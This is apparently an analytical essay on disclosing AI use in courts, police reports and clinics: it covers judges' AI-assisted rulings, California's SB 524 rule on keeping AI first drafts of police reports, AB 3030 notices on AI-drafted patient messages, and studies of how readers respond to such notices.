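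If a court has the power to ask about AI use, most people don't have to explain harmless uses, and the court can demand more detail when a dispute depends on it. But someone first has to suspect that AI was involved. A judge might wonder about the second shopper's polished sentence, particularly if the shopper speaks quite differently in court, but nothing in the third shopper's statement would raise suspicion. Under the English rule, she would at least have to consider the question before signing the declaration, and her lawyer could make it more useful by asking whether she had discussed the accident with a chatbot.

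## Judges: disclosing AI used in reaching a decision

Judges who require lawyers to disclose their use of AI seldom have to disclose their own. A judge who uses AI is accountable for her decision to the parties and to any court that hears an appeal. They know her decision mainly through her published reasons, which she writes after deciding.

### What published reasons can't show

A judge's reasons are usually a good check on the decision. The losing party can search them for a mistake of law, a finding that no evidence supports or an argument that the judge ignored, and can ask a higher court to correct it. This works only if the reasons show the mistake, and they may not show one that AI introduced earlier in the process.

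Suppose a tenant sues her landlord over damp, and the judge asks an AI tool to summarise 600 pages of correspondence. The summary mentions only one of the five letters of complaint the tenant sent over two years. The judge concludes that the landlord had little warning, and explains this in her own words with an accurate reference to that letter. The tenant will notice that the other four are missing. But judges don't have to mention every document, so the tenant can't tell whether the judge thought those letters unimportant or never knew about them. An appeal court is likely to uphold the finding of fact because there is evidence for it.

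### A tax judge who disclosed his use of AI

In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a British tax decision from the First-tier Tribunal, the judge volunteered what the tenant would need to know. The case involved eleven appeals over tax on gains made through offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. Judge Christopher McNall had to decide only which documents HMRC, the tax authority, should hand over to the taxpayers. His decision ends with eight paragraphs on his use of AI.

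The judge had used AI "principally" to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did not use AI for legal research. He wrote that he alone had weighed the arguments. He also wrote that the case suited AI because he decided it on written submissions, heard no evidence and did not have to judge anyone's honesty.

This is task-level disclosure, made with the decision itself, when the parties could still act on it. McNall also described Copilot Chat, the private Microsoft tool provided for judges, though he did not say outright that he had used it. His statement of what he had not used AI for is especially helpful because it rules out precedents invented by a chatbot. The word "principally" allows for other uses that he did not describe.

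McNall ordered HMRC to search again and disclose more correspondence, but refused the taxpayers' request for HMRC's internal documents. Both sides had 56 days to apply for permission to appeal. They had written the submissions that the AI summarised, so they could compare his account of their arguments with the originals. If his account omitted an important argument, they might have had a ground of appeal even without knowing he had used AI, but his disclosure of that use suggested how the omission could have happened and gave them a reason to ask for the summaries.

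The decision does not reveal whether McNall kept the summaries, or whether he read them before the submissions. The parties would also have had a much harder task if the AI had summarised thousands of pages of evidence instead of a few rounds of argument.

### Two American judges who disclosed it later

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders containing obvious errors. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit involving the drug company CorMedix. The opinion attributed false quotations to the defendants and to earlier decisions, and misstated the outcomes of cases, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His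 order named people who had nothing to do with the case and misquoted the law.

Lawyers for the defendants found the errors in both cases, and on 23 July Neals withdrew his opinion and Wingate replaced his order. Neither judge told the parties at the time that AI was involved. Wingate called the mistakes "clerical", and Neals wrote only, in a footnote to his final opinion, that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft.

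Both judges gave explanations in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, wrote to them. Neals (2025) said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and against his chambers' policy. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information from the case file. Each judge said that an early draft had gone out without the usual review.

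The letters are as detailed as McNall's statement, naming the tool and the task. But the judges wrote them three to four months after the orders and addressed them to the federal courts' administrators for a senator, not to the parties. By then the parties could no longer use the information to challenge the orders, which had been withdrawn.

Mississippi's lawyers found the order's errors within days, so an earlier disclosure would have helped the state more in judging how AI had influenced the decision. Wingate said that by "clerical" he meant a failure to check some information, not a flaw in the core legal reasoning or the outcome. If the state had known in July that Perplexity was used, it could have asked which parts of the order came from the tool and what the judge had decided before he saw the draft.

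It could also have asked him to preserve the original for comparison. Both judges removed their faulty orders from the public record, saying they did not want anyone to rely on them. Grassley asked them to restore the orders, and Wingate refused. The clerk's office kept a copy, and a later motion in the case includes the original, so the state could see what had changed but not which of the unchanged sentences the AI had written.

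Mississippi eventually got a stronger remedy. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that in October 2026 the appeal court cancelled a longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had issued against the same law and sent the case to another judge. Wingate's orders had cited fabricated parties and quotations and a case that did not exist. An opponent can check errors like these, but the tenant in the damp case would have no evidence as clear to show an appeal court.

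Most litigants also have less capable lawyers than a state government or a drug company has, or no lawyer at all. In a speech reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley feared that the truth might never come out if the same thing happened to a poor or unrepresented litigant.

### What the rules ask of judges

Judges in England and Wales face limits on how they use AI but generally don't have to disclose that use. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), updated that October, lists summarising as a potentially useful task and recommends against using AI for legal research or analysis. Judges must always read the underlying documents. But they are "not generally obliged" to describe their research or preparatory work, which includes summarising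 the evidence.

A judge who followed the reading rule in the damp case would have seen the other four letters. But, like the asylum caseworkers, she might still have read them with the summary in mind, and nobody outside her office can confirm that she read everything. If a litigant without a lawyer appears to have used a chatbot, the guidance also lets the judge ask what he did to check its accuracy, but it doesn't give him a right to ask the judge the same question.

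On 9 October 2026 the judiciary added a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to complement its guidance. *England* (Scottish Legal News) reports that the statement bars AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes its requirement that the responsible judge review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Pilots have tested AI for summaries, chronologies and document analysis, which could all affect how a judge sees the facts before starting to reason about them. Neither report mentions a duty to tell the parties.

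American federal judges have only interim guidance, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts circulated on 31 July 2025, about a week after the two withdrawals. The Office (2025) told Grassley that the guidance cautions against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users verify all output independently. The guidance also recommends that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom, so a judge could comply by considering the question and deciding not to disclose.

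California's disclosure rules are stricter for a court's publicity than for its rulings. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) requires courts that allow generative AI to label any public work that consists entirely of AI output, such as a leaflet, and to name the system and describe how they used it. This rule applies to judges only when they are not deciding cases. When deciding a case, a judge "should consider" disclosure if she uses AI to create content for the public. A judge who relied on an AI summary of the evidence would not have to consider disclosing it, because the summary isn't content for the public.

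Quebec's courts have instead restricted how judges use AI. In March 2026 *La Presse* reported that a judgment there contained invented cases. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes the guidelines that the province's courts then adopted together. Judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have written, and to find information within a specified set of sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence or draft reasons. The parties still depend on the judge to follow these limits.

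As far as accounts of these published rules show, none gives the parties a right to know that AI helped a judge reach a decision. No court in these places appears to have created such a right in 2026.

### How many judges use AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey sent to 502 randomly chosen federal judges in December 2025, of whom 112 replied. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one daily or weekly. Thirty percent used AI for legal research and 15.5% used it to review documents. Two judges (1.8%) reported using it to make decisions, and 4.5% to inform them. These figures are rough because fewer than a quarter of the judges replied. They may also already be too low, since Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say*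 (2026) reported by March 2026 that federal judges were increasingly trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings.

The answers also show how a disclosure duty could fail without anyone lying. Fifteen judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work" after reporting in an earlier answer that they used one of the tools, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges forgot, or used AI too rarely to count it. Another judge reported using no AI but said their spouse used it and passed on the research. Under a rule that covered only the judge's own use, that judge would have nothing to declare.

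Judges may know even less about their staff's use of AI. Some told Jaitley and colleagues that they did not know whether their clerks used it, and about a quarter had no official policy on it. Neals had a policy, but his intern broke it by using ChatGPT without telling him, so he could not have disclosed that use when he issued the opinion. Any duty on judges to tell the parties would therefore need a matching duty on staff to tell the judge.

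### Is AI like a law clerk?

The best argument against disclosure is that judges have always had help that the parties never see. A law clerk, often a recent graduate, may research the law, summarise the evidence and write the first draft of an opinion. The judge signs the final version and answers for it, but does not publish the draft or reveal which ideas were the clerk's. A judge who adopts a clerk's draft without thinking is unduly influenced by it, just as she would be by an AI's, and courts have not responded by requiring judges to disclose drafts.

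But a clerk answers to the judge. If a clerk's summary mentions one letter of complaint, the judge can ask whether there were others, and the clerk can explain why he left them out. A clerk who expects such questions has a reason to be careful. A chatbot will also produce an explanation if the judge asks, but it may sound plausible without being the real reason. The judge can also discipline a clerk, as Wingate and Neals indicated they had done with their staff.

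This difference is real, but the two American cases show that it offers limited protection. Both the clerk and the intern were answerable to a judge, and the orders were still issued with errors. The AI material entered the orders through their work, so the unpublished drafts included AI's contribution. That may be common, since almost 40% of the judges surveyed reported that others in their chambers used AI for legal research. The tradition of keeping clerks' work private developed when clerks' drafts were their own work.

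AI is easier to oversee than a clerk in one respect, because a chatbot can save the whole conversation, as the AI coaching in R v FGD showed. A judge's conversations with her clerk usually leave no record.

The comparison between AI and a clerk is weakest across the courts as a whole. A clerk's blind spot affects one judge's cases, but if a widely used AI model tends to leave out repeated complaints because they look like duplicates, it could disadvantage tenants in hundreds of courts. Appeal judges might use the same model to summarise the appeal papers and miss the same complaints. Each judge could believe she had reached her view independently, as might peer reviewers who consult similar chatbots.

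Nobody appears to have measured such an effect in real courts, but the conditions for it exist. In April 2025 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) put Copilot Chat on the devices of judges throughout England and Wales. Among the American judges surveyed, 38% had used Westlaw's AI research tools and 29% had used ChatGPT, while most other tools had few users or none. The head of civil justice in England and Wales expected AI to enter every aspect of judges' work (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, 2026).

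Although tool-level disclosure reveals very little about a single case, it would let courts trace the affected cases if someone later found that a system omitted a certain kind of evidence. Courts could record which system the judge used for each decision in an internal register, without printing anything in the judgment. England's new steering group on judicial AI would be a natural choice to keep the register, since it has to assess every new product.

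### Private deliberation and extra appeals

Judges also need privacy to think. A judge may try out an argument, find it weak and drop it, and she would be less willing to do so if the losing party could later quote it against her. Her prompts could reveal such tentative views, as a lawyer's can. This is a strong objection to giving the parties every prompt, but not to a statement like McNall's, which revealed nothing about his doubts or changes of mind.

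The other fear is that disclosure will produce a wave of appeals by people whose only complaint is that the judge used AI. McNall's decision quotes a test that would defeat most of them. A fair reading of a judge's decision must make clear that the judge has "brought their own independent judgment to bear". But the test depends on the written decision, and the damp judgment would pass because its reasoning is clear and the words are the judge's own. An appeal alleging AI influence would therefore be easy to reject, even in the rare case where it was justified.

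Supporters of disclosure also argue that it maintains confidence in the courts. Grassley said the judges' refusal to accept responsibility and the unexplained removal of their orders had damaged that confidence. Concealing an error probably does more harm than admitting it early, but that doesn't show that people will trust a sound decision more because it comes with an AI notice. Optional disclosure also exposes the judges who choose it to challenges that others avoid. Requiring every judge to disclose would remove that disadvantage.

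A workable rule could require judges to state when they have used AI to summarise evidence or arguments, research the law or suggest an outcome, and to keep the output until the time for appealing has passed. A party who wanted an appeal court to examine the output would first have to identify something specific that the judge overlooked or misstated in the decision. The appeal judges could then read the output privately and release only the relevant part.

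The tenant would qualify because she could point to the four letters, and the appeal court would find that the summary had left them out. A litigant who objected only to the notice would not qualify, nor would one whose evidence the summary had included in full but made sound weak. To detect that, the appeal court would need to know what the judge had thought before reading the summary.

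## Police reports in California: keeping the AI's first draft

Police reports shape a criminal case long before a judge gives reasons for a decision. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), the California Public Defenders Association argues that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on these reports when filing charges. Judges also use them to decide whether to detain someone before trial. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* adds that officers typically depend on their reports when they testify months later, so an error in the report can carry over into the testimony.

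SB 524 is a California law that requires police to keep the AI's first draft of such a report.

### How a recording becomes a report

The best-known drafting product is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells Tasers and dominates the American market for police body cameras. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later she can request a draft. She selects the recordings, the type of incident and a length, and can type or dictate extra details. A language model then writes the narrative, by default in the first person, with bracketed gaps for information missing from the recording. The officer fills the gaps, edits the text and signs a statement that the report accurately represents her recollection.

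The tool doesn't use the video, so it can describe a gesture only if somebody mentioned it or the model inferred it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that these systems infer as well as transcribe, in response to an Oklahoma City detective's claim that everything in an AI-drafted report "was heard". It cited a medical case in which an AI system described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles.

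Even an accurate draft can contain things the officer doesn't remember. Fortune (2024) reported that an Oklahoma City sergeant praised a draft for including the colour of a getaway car, which another officer had mentioned but the sergeant didn't recall hearing. The detail may well have been right, but someone reading only the finished report couldn't tell that it came from the recording and not from his memory. English civil courts want witness statements in the witness's own words for much the same reason.

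### The drafts that Axon did not keep

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group, examined police records and Axon's manuals and concluded that Axon had designed Draft One to avoid meaningful audits. The product did not save the original draft. Its logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed for it, but not which words the officer had changed.

An Axon product manager said at a public discussion that Draft One does not keep the AI's first draft because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody makes an officer save every version she types. EFF answered that a typed report has one author, while a Draft One report has two. EFF's argument is stronger, because an officer has at least thought every sentence she types, even the ones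 she deletes, but may never have thought a sentence that the AI wrote and she left in. Axon's user guide gives a more innocent reason for part of the design, which is to avoid storing reports outside a police department's own records system.

Axon's *FAQ* (2025) nevertheless describes a programme in which the company's software compares participating agencies' drafts with their submitted reports and summarises the officers' edits, so that Axon can improve the product.

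### What SB 524 requires

The governor signed SB 524 in October 2025, making California the second state, after Utah, to legislate on AI-written police reports. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, has five main requirements.

| Requirement | Level of disclosure | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part" | Task-level, in the vaguest terms | Everyone who reads the report |
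| The name of every AI program used | Tool-level | Everyone who reads the report |
| The officer's signature, verifying that she reviewed the report and its facts are true | None, but it establishes who is responsible | Everyone who reads the report |
| The AI's first draft, kept as long as the report | Passage-level, once someone compares it with the report | The police agency, and anyone who obtains it from them |
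| A record of who used the AI and on which footage | Part of prompt-level | The police agency, and anyone who obtains it from them |

The law itself does not give the defence a right to see the last two items, so a defence lawyer has to seek them through discovery or a court order. The law also does not require the agency to keep the footage as long as the draft, although the draft is much less useful without the footage. An earlier version of the bill would have required a record of who made changes to a report, but legislators dropped that requirement.

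The law covers software that drafts reports from camera recordings or enhances an officer's dictated report, so it may not cover an officer who types rough notes into an ordinary chatbot.

The notice also makes it easier to trace the affected cases if the software proves faulty, as a register of judges' AI tools would. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, who did not require a notice, told EFF that they couldn't list the reports written with Draft One. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office in Florida, which required one, searched for the product's name and found more than 3,000 reports.

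The bill's sponsor wrongly told legislators that Draft One could already do everything the bill required. Axon was not storing the drafts. Axon then announced a retention feature for December 2025, citing new legislation. The feature is off by default, so a California agency has to turn it on. Another setting deletes each draft when its footage is deleted, which would break the law if the agency kept the report longer than the footage. In its guide, Axon warns agencies in that position not to use the setting.

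### A hand near the waist

Suppose an officer stops a man near a burglary, pats him down and finds a knife. American police may pat down someone they have stopped if they reasonably suspect he is armed, so the officer's grounds for the search matter. In the AI's draft, the man "reached toward his waist". The officer was watching the man's friend at that moment and doesn't remember this, but it sounds plausible, so she leaves it in and signs the report.

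The notice shows the man's lawyer that Draft One wrote some or all of the report, but it would be identical if the officer had rewritten every sentence. It is useful to her mainly as a sign that there should be a draft and an audit trail she can ask for.

The final report is more misleading than the notice. It uses "I" throughout, so the gesture reads as something the officer saw. The lawyer can question her about it in court, but by then she may have reread the report several times and may sincerely believe she remembers the gesture.

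The lawyer compares the draft with the report and finds the same sentence in both, so the officer didn't add it while editing. In the footage, nobody mentions the man's waist, but a second officer shouts, "Hands where I can see them!" The model may have inferred from this that the man reached for his waist. If the video shows his hands in the air throughout, the sentence is false. If his hands are out of view, only the officer's signature supports it. Even if he did reach for his waist, the lawyer can ask whether the officer noticed at the time, because a movement the officer didn't see can't have given her a reason to search him.

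The officer might also have typed or dictated the detail into the tool before it wrote the draft. The audit trail shows whether she supplied extra details, but Axon does not store the details themselves. If she did, the lawyer can't tell, even from the "AI" draft, whether the gesture came from the officer's memory or the model. The tool also suggests details to add, based on the transcript, and a suggestion about the man's hands could have given the officer the idea.

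Comparing the draft with the final report works better when the officer has removed something. If the draft quoted the man as saying "I live here" and the final report did not, the lawyer would find the deletion in minutes and could ask about it. Without the draft, she would have to notice the omission while watching the footage.

Kept drafts might also reveal patterns across many cases. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, notes that a company selling both drafting software and other police equipment has an interest in how reports describe that equipment. He raises this as a risk and doesn't claim to have caught a company acting on that interest. If a tool regularly left out Taser use, for example, an auditor could find the omissions by comparing a large sample of drafts with their footage.

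### Whether officers catch the errors

In the most relevant experiments, at Carnegie Mellon University, researchers gave experienced officers prewritten reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order, and asked them to make corrections. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They were doing a university exercise and had no training in editing AI text, so they might do better with real cases and training. But officers who miss an invented knife could easily miss a smaller error, such as a false statement that a suspect's hand was near his waist.

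Published studies don't seem to have measured how much officers edit AI drafts in practice. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and his colleagues had 92 senior officers rate 80 finished reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, without saying which were which. The ACLU of Oregon reports that the AI-assisted reports were no better overall and scored lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. The accuracy result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the officers were judging how accurate the reports seemed, and accuracy was one of five measures. If the five were independent, at least one would show a difference that large by chance about one time in six. In Axon's own study, 24 experts preferred Draft One's terminology and coherence and rated its completeness and neutrality about the same as those of officers' own reports.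 Neither study can show whether the drafts changed what officers reported.

In a trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, Draft One saved officers no meaningful time, though they felt more efficient. Axon disputes that the tool saves no time, and says it saved officers 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports in its first year. Matthew Barter, the police lieutenant who helped run the study, told Proof News, in *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*, that there is "a lot less thinking to do". He believes officers spent the time they might have saved on checking and correcting drafts, which is encouraging. But some of the thinking they no longer do may be recalling an event and deciding how to describe it, which is part of what makes a report the officer's own.

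### Prosecutors who refuse the drafts

In September 2024, the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office in Seattle became the first in the country to announce that it would not accept AI-generated police reports, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025). The office's memo described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The office feared that an officer would swear to such a report in court and the defence would prove it wrong. The Federation of American Scientists notes that defence lawyers could bring up the mistake for years, whenever that officer testified.

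In a statement published by GeekWire, Axon replied that Draft One uses only the audio transcript, that the company had calibrated it to minimise speculation, and that officers remain responsible for their reports. None of this would have protected an officer who signed a report without noticing it was false.

Refusing AI-assisted reports is a reasonable policy for a prosecutor who can't see the drafts, but it is hard to enforce. The senior officers in Adams's study had approved police reports for 22 years on average, yet they identified the AI-assisted ones no better than chance. A prosecutor would probably have to rely on officers to admit using AI.

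### Storage, cost and discovery

The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers, opposed the bill partly because of the cost of storing drafts, training officers and maintaining the audit trail. It objected to keeping "all drafts", but the law requires only the first, a short text file that takes up far less storage than hours of video. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025) cites an estimate that compliance could cost the state's roughly 600 agencies more than $150,000 in total. At $150,000, the average would be $250 per agency. McWhinney's *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (2026) reports that San Diego's police, who banned AI-written reports earlier in 2026, are now considering a product under a contract worth between $500,000 and $3 million. Keeping drafts costs so little compared with such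 a contract that the expense is a poor reason not to keep them.

The association also feared that the rule would cover spelling checkers, but the law's narrow definition of AI largely prevents that. It also worried that officers could be disciplined for honest record-keeping mistakes. This worry is fair, particularly while Axon's retention setting is off by default, because an agency's administrator could cause the violation without the officer knowing.

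Discovery raises a more serious objection. Every kept draft is another document that prosecutors may have to review and hand over, and the defence could use trivial differences to suggest that an officer changed her story. SB 524 limits the second problem by providing that a draft is not the officer's statement. If the model wrote that the man ran and she corrected it to "walked", she has fixed the software's mistake without contradicting herself. The remaining "disclosure headaches" are mostly work that a fair trial needs, because the defence can't challenge an AI-written sentence without knowing that AI wrote it.

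### Sentences the officer left alone

Comparing the AI's first draft with the final report shows what the officer edited, but not whether she checked the parts she left alone. If one officer replayed the recording to confirm that the man reached toward his waist, and another skimmed past that sentence, their drafts and reports would still be identical.

Axon offers agencies two settings meant to make officers read the draft carefully. One requires them to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%. Moved words count as changes, so an officer could meet the 10% minimum by describing the knife and rearranging a paragraph, without looking at the sentence about the waist. The other setting inserts absurd errors, such as a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which officers must remove before submitting the report. An officer can spot such errors without remembering anything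 about the arrest.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests planting errors of the kind AI makes and monitoring whether officers correct them. This would directly measure whether officers check their reports. Before a report reached a prosecutor, the software would have to remove any planted error the officer had missed. A department could learn which officers needed training, though it still couldn't prove that an officer had checked a particular sentence.

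For that, the lawyer would need the officer's own account from before she saw the draft. Draft One already lets officers dictate such an account, and Axon could store it instead of discarding it. The department would have to require the account every time and keep it with the first draft. A brief account might leave out a gesture that the officer did see, so an omission wouldn't prove that she hadn't seen it. But if her account didn't mention the man's waist, his lawyer would have a good reason to ask where the sentence came from.

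## Notices to patients, and what readers do with repeated notices

Since January 2025, a California law known as AB 3030 has required hospitals and doctors to put a notice on some of the messages they write to patients with AI. The law doesn't require them to keep the drafts, although California police must keep the first draft of an AI-written report.

Many of the messages are replies to patients who write to their doctors through an online portal. The medical records software can now draft a reply with a language model, and the doctor can send the draft, edit it, or replace it with her own.

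### A notice that review removes

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's health. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt. A letter or email must begin with a prominent disclaimer that generative AI produced it. In an online chat or a video, the disclaimer must stay visible throughout, and in an audio message it must play at the start and the end. The message must also explain how to contact a human.

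The disclaimer doesn't have to name the system, so it reveals less than a tool-level disclosure would. The contact instructions are probably more useful, because a patient who notices an error about her medication in the message knows whom to tell.

These requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Legislators added this exemption by amendment, according to the Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill. The law doesn't define a review. The reviewer doesn't have to be the patient's doctor or open the patient's medical record, and nobody has to document what the reviewer did.

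Suppose a patient writes that she has felt dizzy since starting a blood pressure drug. An AI drafts a reassuring reply that says this is common and advises her to drink more water and stand up slowly. The draft doesn't take into account a note in her record that she fainted last month. One doctor opens the record, finds the note and asks her to come in. Another reads only the draft, thinks it sounds sensible and sends it ten seconds later. Neither doctor has to include a notice, although a clinic that sent the same draft automatically would.

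The law therefore gives clinics a reason to have a licensed person read each message, which has some value, but no further reason to have that person read it carefully. Careful reading takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of a portal that drafts replies with AI, in which errors and unnecessary details left doctors with more editing to do. A clinic that wants to save time and avoid the notice will do best to have the reader only skim each message.

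Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, has a similar exemption for published text on matters of public interest, if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. It doesn't cover a doctor's private reply to a patient. But guidelines the European Commission (2026) issued in July define the review much more strictly than California does. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge, deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar or giving cursory approval is not enough, and the exemption is lost if AI makes a substantive change after the review. The second doctor would fail this test, although a regulator would need some evidence of how she had read the draft.

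Another California law, AB 1979, may soon require more of her clinic. From January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, clinics will have to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff keep their independent judgment when an AI system informs a patient's care. The law covers systems that produce a recommendation or analysis to aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. That could include a system whose draft in effect advises a dizzy patient to stay on her drug.

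Patients still won't always learn that AI was involved. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the state's Medical Practice Act does not require doctors to tell patients that they use AI. If a doctor asks a chatbot what to advise and then types the reply herself, AB 3030 doesn't appear to apply, because AI did not generate the message.

### Whether doctors catch the errors

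An exemption for reviewed messages makes sense if review removes most of the errors. Biro and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each doctor handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics reported that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error. A summary by epocrates puts the number who failed to deal adequately with the errors at 13 to 15, or about 70%.

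Under AB 3030, those faulty replies could all have gone out without a notice, because a licensed doctor had read them.

This was a small study with imaginary patients, and the doctors may take more care when a real person could be harmed. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which should have made the doctors more alert. It would be harder to stay alert in a clinic where one draft in a hundred is wrong. The study also can't show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made writing every reply themselves.

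Doctors in real clinics often reject or edit the software's drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts over about ten months. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports the same reluctance in real-world pilots, where clinicians also had to edit nearly all the drafts they sent. But a doctor may reject a draft because it is too long, and AI drafts are usually longer than doctors' own replies. She may also fix a draft's tone and miss a wrong dose. The rejections and edits therefore don't show that she would have caught the error about the dizzy patient.

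A hypothetical example shows how this affects the notice. Suppose AI drafts 1,000 messages for a clinic, and 5% contain a serious error. Doctors review 800 of them, which contain 40 errors, and miss 70% of those errors, as in the simulation. The clinic then sends 28 faulty messages without a notice. It sends the other 200 messages unreviewed with a notice, and 10 of those are faulty. Messages with the notice therefore have a 5% chance of a serious error, compared with 3.5% for those without, and nearly three-quarters of the faulty messages have no notice. Messages with the notice could even have fewer errors than those without, because a sensible clinic would leave only its simplest messages unreviewed.

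Better reviewing would make the notice more informative. If the doctors caught 90% of the errors, only 0.5% of the messages without a notice would be faulty, and patients who saw the notice would have good reason to be more careful. The exemption's main advantage is that it can make the notice a sign that nobody qualified has read the message, but this depends entirely on how well people review.

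Clinics can check whether doctors review AI drafts before sending them. The New York researchers used audit logs that the medical records system already produced. If a clinic kept each draft, the message sent, and a record of how long the doctor spent on it, a medical board investigating a complaint could compare them. A long time on screen wouldn't prove that the doctor had read carefully, but four seconds on a 200-word message would be hard to defend as a review. A clinic could also give its staff practice messages containing errors, as the Federation of American Scientists suggests for police reports.

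### What patients think of the notice

Clinics may worry that patients will dislike learning that AI wrote to them. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested this at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. In late 2023 they invited 2,511 members of a volunteer advisory panel, nearly all of them past or current patients, and 1,455 took part.

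Over three weeks, participants read up to three imaginary exchanges, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether doctors or GPT-3.5 had written the reply, and whether the participant was told that a human wrote it, told that AI wrote it, or told nothing. Some labels were therefore false, which let the researchers separate the effects of the text and the label.

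Participants preferred the AI's replies to the doctors', rating them 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale for satisfaction and 0.43 higher for how cared for they felt. The AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed. Telling participants that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by a smaller amount, 0.13 points compared with telling them a human had written it and 0.09 compared with telling them nothing. Satisfaction rates were 78% for replies labelled as AI, 81% for unlabelled replies and 82% for replies labelled as human.

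The researchers found no sign that the label mattered more for one kind of author or for a more serious topic. If the effects of author and label add up, an AI reply with an honest label would score about 0.2 points higher than a doctor's reply with no label. A clinic that always disclosed its use of AI would therefore have little reason to worry about its satisfaction scores, and it could put a notice on reviewed messages as well.

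Participants rated unlabelled replies about the same as those labelled as human. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human author unless someone tells them otherwise. If so, the woman with the dizziness will believe that her doctor thought about her question and wrote the answer, when the doctor spent ten seconds approving it.

The team also asked participants to rank five possible notices. Of the 893 who replied, a third ranked this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." If AI wrote the message and Dr. T. only read it, this notice is misleading. It probably wouldn't satisfy AB 3030 either, which requires telling the patient that generative AI produced the message.

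The panel was older and better educated than the people who declined to take part, and attitudes to AI may have changed in the three years since. A bigger limitation for an overseer is that the experiment measured satisfaction, and people may be very satisfied with false reassurance. To find out whether a notice protects patients, researchers would have to put errors in the messages and compare how many readers question them with and without a notice.

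### One line or a full account

An experiment on news articles comes closer to measuring what readers do with a notice. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read twelve short articles in three sessions. AI had lightly edited some of the articles and largely written others. The first session had no notices. In the other two, one group saw a one-line notice above each article, such as one describing it as "largely generated with the help of an AI tool". The other group saw a fuller notice that listed the tasks AI had performed, confirmed that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

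After each article, readers rated it for fairness, bias and accuracy, and could spend a token to see which news organisation's story the article was based on. They believed their tokens were limited. At the end of each session they decided whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

| Measure | No notice | One line | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
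| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions after which readers would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

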